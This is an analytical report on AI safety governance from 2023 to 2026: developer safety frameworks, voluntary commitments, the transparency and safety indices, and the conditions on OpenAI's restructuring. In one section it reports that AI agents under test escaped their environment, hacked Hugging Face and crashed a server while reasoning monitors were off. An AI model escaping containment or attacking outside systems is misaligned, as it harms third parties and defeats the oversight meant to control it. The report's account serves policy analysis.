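Anthropic described four ways it had hoped the 2023 policy would work. It did so in 2026, while defending a major rewrite, but it had already mentioned two of them in its statement to the British government.

Anthropic intended the policy to be a "forcing function" inside the company. If a model could not launch without certain safeguards, everyone who wanted it to launch would have a reason to help build them, including by giving safety engineers the staff and computing time they needed. Anthropic credits the policy with speeding up its work on filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is plausible, but the company has not published evidence of how it would have divided its staff and money without the policy.

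Anthropic also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, in what it called a "race to the top". A reform that began inside one company would then become an outside benchmark for the others. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic's. Some companies also built similar filters against biological weapons. They may have been copying Anthropic or responding separately to the same danger.

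The other two hopes depended on governments. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to use the test results to persuade other companies and governments that everyone needed safeguards. It also expected to need governments' help with later safeguards, such as protecting models from the most capable states, and hoped the danger would be obvious to everyone by then. Anthropic says both hopes went largely unmet. The policy seems to have worked best where only Anthropic's staff or other developers had to act.

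### Whether the Seoul deadline produced new frameworks

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, setting out thresholds for intolerable risk and how they would keep risks below those thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024) also commits them not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases. Each company set its own thresholds, and no government could penalise a company that missed the deadline.

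The governments were largely asking other companies to copy what three developers had already done. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices like the framework OpenAI had adopted in 2023. OpenAI (2025) met the deadline with a progress report on 7 February that still linked to that framework. Google DeepMind (2025) issued a revised version of its own framework on 4 February, so the deadline may have affected the timing.

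The pledge could make the most difference to the 13 signatories that had no framework. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from seven of them: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. The other six had not published one. Two more of the twelve frameworks on METR's list came from Magic and Nvidia. Montreal AI Ethics Institute names Nvidia among the 20 organisations that eventually signed the pledge.

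The timing suggests that the deadline mattered. METR's 2024 comparison covered only the three early frameworks and mentioned Magic's in a footnote, so most of the others probably appeared as the deadline approached or after it. The British government also offered practical help. For a conference on the commitments, its AI safety institute, AISI, asked what resources would be useful to companies that did not yet have a framework.

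Some of the seven companies would probably have published frameworks without the pledge. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had rivals with frameworks, and the EU was preparing rules for large models. The pledge is more likely to have led smaller developers such as Naver, G42 and Cohere to publish, since they faced less public scrutiny, but no public evidence shows what they were planning before May 2024. Six companies broke the same promise with no obvious consequences, so the pledge can only have worked where a company had another reason to keep it.

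According to METR, the new frameworks from G42, Meta and Microsoft include conditions for halting both development and deployment, while those from Amazon, Naver and xAI include conditions only for halting deployment. Cohere's has neither and deals mainly with more ordinary harms, such as malware and discrimination. Of the 13 companies that signed without a framework, only three later published one that covered both parts of the promise not to "develop or deploy".

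### Compliance with the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting employees who might steal model weights. They searched what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

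The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored 13 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
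| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The highest average score, for marking images and sound, is misleading because companies whose models produce neither received full credit. Among the eight companies whose models do produce images or sound, the average was 84 per cent, which is still the highest. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to attract customers.

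The study gives two averages for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, but the detailed scores give it full marks. Either average would be the lowest of the eight. However, a zero does not necessarily mean that a company left its weights unprotected, because companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all.

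Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. To earn it, a company had to publicly identify such a team and show that it had enough resources or the authority to act. This indicator comes closest to measuring whether outside standards strengthened insiders, and the two highest-scoring companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not meet it. They may have given their teams real power without saying so. But a safety employee at either company could have done little with this commitment, because it did not specify how much authority or money a team should have.

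Like SaferAI's framework scores, these scores reflect what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a positive step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

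### Why high scores do not show that the pledge worked

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum may have helped its members comply, since it published technical guidance partly for that purpose.

But the forum's members were already the leading developers and large technology companies, with more safety staff and more public documentation. The first version of the commitments named their models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as the frontier. If officials asked these companies mostly for things they were already doing or planning, early signatories would score well even if the pledge changed nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments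 better.

The scoring also explains a small part of the gap. Companies could earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and most that earned it did so through the forum. That point adds only 3 percentage points to a company's score, and the gap is more than 30.

The data also cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of forum membership, because six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were forum members by the time of the scoring. The exception, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the September group. This might mean that signing early did little by itself, but one company is far too few to settle the question.

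Selection probably makes the pledge look better than it was, though it may have made the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme look worse. A fairer test would apply the same 30 indicators to what the companies published before July 2023 and measure how much each company changed. Researchers could still try this with archived web pages, although companies may have begun publishing more in the weeks before the announcement, once they knew what the White House would ask for.

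## Public scorecards of AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments only once, but two other groups have graded developers repeatedly, so their scorecards can show change over time. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since October 2023. It measures how much companies disclose about their main general-purpose ("foundation") models. The Future of Life Institute has published the AI Safety Index, which grades companies' safety practices, four times since late 2024.

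Neither index can fine a company or withhold anything from it. Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the transparency index, hoped comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The Future of Life Institute says its index works by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

### How the two indices work

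The transparency index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern what happens after release. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing how it protects its model weights from theft. All indicators count equally, so a company earns as much for disclosing water use as for disclosing the level of risk at which it would withhold a model.

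For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to report on all 100 indicators. When an important company did not, they searched its public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to the evidence, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Like the scores for the White House commitments, the results reflect what companies disclose.

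The Safety Index depends much more on judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's staff collect company documents, news reports, results from published safety tests, and answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades within each domain and then averages the domains. It publishes the evidence but not the individual grades, so outsiders cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

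### How much transparency fell

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The editions used different methods, so these scores don't by themselves show that companies opened up while governments were pressing them and closed again when the pressure eased. In 2023 the researchers looked only for information that was already public. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write reports, and companies could earn points for facts they first published in those reports, which explains much of the rise.

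In 2025 both the companies and the indicators changed. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 67–75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
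| Average | 54–55 | 49 | −5 to −6 |

AI21 Labs has a range because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives its fall only as less than 10 points.

These nine companies' scores fell by 5 to 6 points on average, about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. The rest came from changes in who was on the list. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and pulled the 2025 average down by more than 8 points. The five developers that left the list after 2024 had scored above average, and their departure accounts for roughly another 3 points.

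Even the fall of 5 to 6 points is hard to interpret, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by saying that its language model generates text, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Some changes made points easier to earn, such as letting a company name a supplier that holds the missing information.

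Scores also depend on who wrote the reports. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Across the whole 2025 index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and companies that left them to the researchers averaged 25. Part of that gap is probably because secretive companies decline to take part, but part of it reflects facts that only the company could supply. The seven companies other than Anthropic and Mistral fell by only 1 to 2 points on average, so the index gives little evidence that established developers as a group became much more secretive.

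Some companies clearly became less transparent. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model in the 2025 edition. Mistral's earlier flagship was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its weights, but the flagship assessed in 2025 was closed, and Mistral scored zero on disclosing how it had built that model. These examples don't depend on how the researchers worded the indicators, so they are better evidence of backsliding than the averages.

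IBM and Writer became more open in the same political climate. Both sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, so a score of 95 helps it sell them. The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low ranking but see little reward for a high one. The risk of embarrassment did not stop xAI and Midjourney from scoring 14 each.

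Participation fell more sharply than the like-for-like scores. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted wrote reports (74 per cent). In 2025 only 7 of 23 did (30 per cent), and all seven had taken part before. Some of the other earlier participants may have been absent only because the researchers excluded developers that had released no model in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency did not suit a company serving businesses. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score. A company that expects a low score may therefore do better to decline, unless it is prominent enough that the researchers will score it anyway.

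The researchers sent the 2025 requests in April, three months after President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI, so participation may have dropped because companies cared less once political pressure had eased. Other plausible causes are copyright lawsuits, which had given companies a reason to say less about their training data, and huge investments, which had made details of their computing power more valuable to competitors.

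### The Safety Index grades

The first Safety Index, in 2024, covered six companies. By the second, in July 2025, OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, while DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) both failed, as Hardin (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. The two most recent editions gave these overall grades:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score (A = 4.0) |
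|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved, four got worse and three kept the same grade. Small changes mean little. OpenAI, for example, missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If all seven experts had graded every domain, three of them could have closed that gap by each raising one domain grade a single step, such as from C to C+. The institute had also added a new expert and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, between editions.

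DeepSeek's grade rose from F to D and fell back to F within a year. In 2026 it had no published safety framework, and reviewers still found little evidence to judge. The grade changes may therefore reflect how the grading was done more than anything DeepSeek did.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers noted a more detailed safety framework, more testing, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. They also thought Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. But the institute observes that Meta and four other companies published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the index influenced Meta.

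xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It received an F for current harms after people used its Grok chatbot to produce sexualised images of real people, including minors. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and they noted that nothing in xAI's framework linked a dangerous test result to a decision about release. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began. Scores from outsiders had not stopped any of this, although nobody can tell whether xAI would have behaved even worse without them.

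### Objections to the Safety Index

The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and it chooses the experts who grade the companies. Axios points out that several of these experts are prominent advocates who share the institute's concern about advanced AI. One founded Encode, a group that lobbies for regulation. A panel like this may judge every company too harshly.

The institute replies that it picked experts without conflicts of interest, gave them the same evidence, and left the grading to them. Harsh grading would also lower every company's grade without necessarily changing the ranking, which looks broadly similar to the university researchers' ranking. Among the eight companies in both the 2025 transparency index and the 2026 Safety Index, Anthropic ranks first in each, with Google and OpenAI in the next two places. The rank correlation is about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.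 DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth in one index and seventh in the other. But both indices reward companies that publish a lot, so they could agree and both be wrong about which companies are safest.

Two indicators support the critics more directly. One gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The other gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, and a company could run its models carefully and still disagree with it. But the effect on grades is probably small. If experts weighted all indicators in the domain equally, each of these two would make up a sixtieth of the overall grade. Z.ai received a D- even though its chief executive had signed a statement of this kind, according to *AI Company Safety Practices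 Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that business customers decide how to adapt and deploy these models and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The index does include an indicator for preventing customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning (further training), which open developers can hardly do once customers have the weights on their own computers.

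The objection explains only part of Mistral's result. A company with open models can still publish a safety framework, answer a survey and explain how it plans to control more capable systems. The experts marked Mistral down for failing to do such things. Open developers did better than closed ones on transparency in 2025, averaging 50 against 35.

Customers also don't always add the controls that Mistral has in mind. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, found open models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, argues that a business hosting an open model wants it to behave reasonably by default. An index that ignored default behavior would leave out a real difference in risk, though an index could still give open developers more credit for letting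 outsiders inspect their models.

### Whether the scores changed what companies did

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in July 2026 that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half the companies had responded, after little or no interest at first. A response shows that someone at the company thought the survey was worth the staff time, but not that the survey affected a decision. The number of companies responding has also stopped growing. Five of eight responded in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine in 2026.

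A company that changed a practice and gave the index as its reason would be much better evidence, but Tegmark named none. The most promising places to look for such a change are whistleblowing policies, which tell staff how to report dangers and what protection they will have. These policies matter directly to insiders, and the index grades companies on publishing them. OpenAI rose in the July 2025 edition partly because it had published its policy, but it had done so in October 2024, before the first edition came out. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* connects the decision to publish to a public row about agreements that seemed to stop staff from going to regulators.

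In the survey for the December 2025 edition, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to publish more of its whistleblowing policy soon (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025). Later in December, it published the part that covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The survey may have encouraged Anthropic to publish, or Anthropic may have already decided to do so before it responded.

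Other groups were also asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, had been campaigning for this since July 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls Anthropic the first major AI company to publish without pressure from a scandal or regulators, and does not mention the index as a reason. However, SB 53, which became law in California in September, protects whistleblowers, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers suggests publishing such policies. The campaign and the index were also connected, because AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing. Even if outside pressure moved Anthropic, the index's effect cannot be separated from the other influences.

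OpenAI later updated its own whistleblower policy. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* mentions Anthropic's example, new laws and the earlier dispute at OpenAI, but not the index. A scorecard could still have helped indirectly by making the gap between the two companies and their competitors more visible.

The transparency index has much better evidence of an effect, though only on disclosure. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in their reports for the index, and some set up internal procedures for preparing these reports. Wan and colleagues credit the 2025 edition with new disclosures about how companies protect model weights, the weakest area in the study of White House pledges. In that area, 8 of 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed enough for a point, whereas 11 of 16 in the earlier study had earned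 none. The two groups of companies differ, and the researchers are judging their own project, but anyone can check the disclosures in the reports.

These disclosures were probably easy for companies to make compared with delaying a model. It is also unclear whether the index helped employees who already wanted to publish more. They could have used the researchers' request and deadline to get answers from other teams. But nobody has publicly described this happening, and a company's communications staff might have filled in the report without any internal disagreement.

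The new openness did not always last. Roughly half of AI21 Labs' points in 2024 came from information it had not published before. A year later it no longer disclosed computing power, energy use or carbon emissions, all of which it had reported for its earlier model. AI21 was still taking part in the index, so it knew that the researchers would notice.

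## OpenAI's safety staff and the conditions on its restructuring, 2023 to 2026

Disputes inside AI developers seldom become public, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a pledge or a scorecard helped anyone there. OpenAI is the main exception, because since 2023 its directors, researchers and former employees have argued in resignation statements, open letters and court testimony. Two American states also had to decide whether to let the company restructure, which gave them leverage that no scorecard provides.

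### The board, the computing promise and the right to warn

OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit company. On 17 November 2023 its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to staff who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to take them. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

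The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but no outside ally with leverage. They also had no published safety rule to cite, because OpenAI published its framework a month later. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety, so the episode is an imperfect test of a safety reform. But a rule would probably not have protected the directors, because staff could still have taken the business elsewhere.

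The Superalignment team's complaint was more clearly about safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the new team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years, to work out how to control AI more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, moved its members into other research groups, and said this would help it meet its safety goals.

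No outsider had required the promise or measured whether OpenAI kept it. Government attention was strong at the time, and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments within days of the team's break-up. But those commitments set no minimum computing power for safety staff, so the team could not have used them to claim its share.

Insiders had more success in a dispute over what staff were allowed to say. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped the threat and released former staff from most of these promises. On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism and to let staff report dangers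 anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to protect staff who went public after other channels had failed.

The signatories had support from prominent AI scientists and the press. In July, whistleblowers complained to the federal securities regulator, which can punish companies for agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. The letter may have mattered less than the earlier publicity, since OpenAI had already backed down on the agreements. Letting staff speak is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up a fifth of its computing power, so outside support may not be the main reason this demand succeeded.

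### How two states gained leverage

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, which investors had reportedly disliked since the attempt to remove Altman. A public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose, would run the business. The nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a coalition of campaigners and lawyers. One of the statement's signatories, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI.

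OpenAI had incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware and had its headquarters in California. Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, supervise charities, and Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that those of both states could sue over the restructuring. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In terms of the external incentives model, OpenAI wanted a valuable reward from officials who could credibly refuse it.

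In May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to prompting by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) mentioned its discussions with both offices, along with its own deliberation and advice from civic leaders. Both had reason to overstate the officials' influence, Jennings to take credit and OpenAI to flatter them. But their accounts agree, and OpenAI changed the plan while the officials could still block it, so the officials' influence was probably substantial.

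Former employees, Nobel laureates and more than 50 California nonprofits had also campaigned against the original plan. Most had no legal means of stopping it, but they could supply arguments to officials who did. This case is better evidence than anything in the scorecards' record that outside leverage can help reformers, although some of the reformers had already left OpenAI. It may be hard to repeat with other developers. A spokesman for Jennings told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that states seldom intervene at this level and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. Google and Meta have no controlling charity for an attorney general to supervise.

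### The conditions of October 2025

Bonta and Jennings agreed in October 2025 not to object to the revised restructuring. The main safety conditions in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Delaware's terms largely match, are:

- On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
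- The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, remains part of the nonprofit. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and must receive the safety information its directors receive. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, who is also Gray Swan's chief scientist.
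- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The committee's veto predated the agreement. OpenAI had created the committee in May 2024, soon after Superalignment broke up, and the agreement refers to powers that the nonprofit's board granted the committee that September. The states therefore made an internal reform harder to undo, as veto players did for equality bodies in eastern Europe. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had no say over the company's safety decisions.

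The California agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. The Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and a committee of nonprofit directors must be available twice a year. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement argues that the attorneys general could also use charity law to intervene if the nonprofit's directors allow a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

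Some of the terms are weaker than they look. OpenAI must tell Bonta's office before it materially changes the committee's authority, but does not need his consent. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. It must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, so an attorney general who objected would have that long to prepare a legal challenge.

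The people who exercise the nonprofit's powers also have divided loyalties. When the agreement took effect, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this could bias the committee towards faster releases. Shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

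The agreement gives ordinary employees very little. It does not protect staff who report dangers, although the right-to-warn letter had called for such protection 16 months earlier. Only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties, so an employee who saw a breach would have to persuade an official to act.

### Whether the committee used its powers

The best evidence that the committee has influence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He added that nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The testimony is fairly strong evidence because delays are costly and Kolter was under oath. But he gave no dates, so the delays may have come before the agreement, when the committee already had similar powers.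 They show that the committee was working, but not that the states' conditions improved its work.

Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony weakens that objection, at least for releases. The nonprofit also tried to assert control in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, but the attempt failed. Asking for a delay threatens employees' jobs and shares much less than removing their chief executive does, which may be why the committee has met less resistance.

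In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI gave the additional seat on the nonprofit's board to Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped Anthropic's first framework. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still served on both boards, and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity during a safety scandal. Still, OpenAI had to fill the seat by a deadline, and it chose someone with real expertise. By contrast, six companies ignored the Seoul deadline.

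### Departures and the move under research

The conditions protected a committee of directors but not the safety staff whose work it reviews. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the move would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches.

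OpenAI had given a similar explanation when it dispersed the Superalignment team. The explanation could be right, because a separate team that sees a model only shortly before launch may find problems too late to fix them easily. But a manager responsible for both research and safety may be less willing to let a safety concern delay research. To judge the move, outsiders would need to know how often safety staff changed a decision before and after it, and OpenAI has published no such record.

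In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July (relayed in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company had hired a head of preparedness earlier in the year. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts preparedness among four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, but given the dispute, it is reasonably clear only that the other three were dissolved.

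None of the states' published conditions stopped OpenAI from reorganising these teams. The most relevant condition requires the company to supply the nonprofit with resources. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If the committee has to rely on the company's staff for information, the independence of those staff matters a great deal. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule another internal body, the Safety Advisory Group.

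### The Hugging Face incident

That July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, says that staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

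The committee's explicit power to halt releases was of little use here, because the danger arose before any release. Its duty to review how OpenAI develops models was broad enough to cover the tests, but the committee could act only on problems it knew about. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation. The company paused some training and testing that August, but the coalition's account does not mention the committee taking part in that decision.

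This incident counts seriously against OpenAI's safety practices, but it does not prove the company broke the agreement. Directors may have considered only the mission and still misjudged the risk, or they may never have heard about the test. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that the mission must come first, which seems fair given how little is public. When the coalition wrote in September, OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on its mission.

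### What the attorneys general did next

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office said it was also looking into other cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Delaware had served its own investigative subpoena by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

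On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

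The court has not yet tested Bonta's allegations. His public nuisance and unfair competition claims rest on general state laws, which he could have used against a developer that had never signed an agreement. The suit therefore shows that California was willing to act after granting approval, but not that the 2025 conditions gave it the power to do so. The agreement's regular meetings do not seem to have given Bonta all the information he wanted either. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

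In a joint letter after the incident, fifteen other states called on OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The 2025 agreement lacked this protection. The states also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. OpenAI did not need these states' approval, and their letter cannot compel it to meet either demand, but they said the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws that they enforce.

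### How far the restructuring resembles joining the EU

The attorneys general had the most influence before they approved OpenAI's restructuring, just as the EU has the most influence over a country before it joins. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control while they could still object. Once they had approved the restructuring, investors held shares in the new company, and undoing the arrangement would have been very disruptive. An official who has approved a deal may also hesitate to say that it is going badly, as the European Commission did with Bulgaria and Romania. Bonta, however, sued less than 13 months after his approval.

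He could do so because the states kept much stronger powers over OpenAI than the EU has over a member state's democracy. Each attorney general can go to court alone, while EU governments need one another's agreement to act. The main risk is that the attorneys general might lose interest. Both are elected, and a successor with different priorities could leave the agreement in force but never use it.

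Outside pressure on OpenAI rose sharply in the year after approval, so the case cannot yet show whether the committee would keep its influence if officials stopped paying attention. A planned public share sale, reportedly in 2027 or sooner, may be a harder test because new investors could press for faster releases, and the nonprofit's directors would have to decide whether to keep the special shares on which its control depends.

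## Pressure weakens and companies rewrite their promises, January 2025 to July 2026

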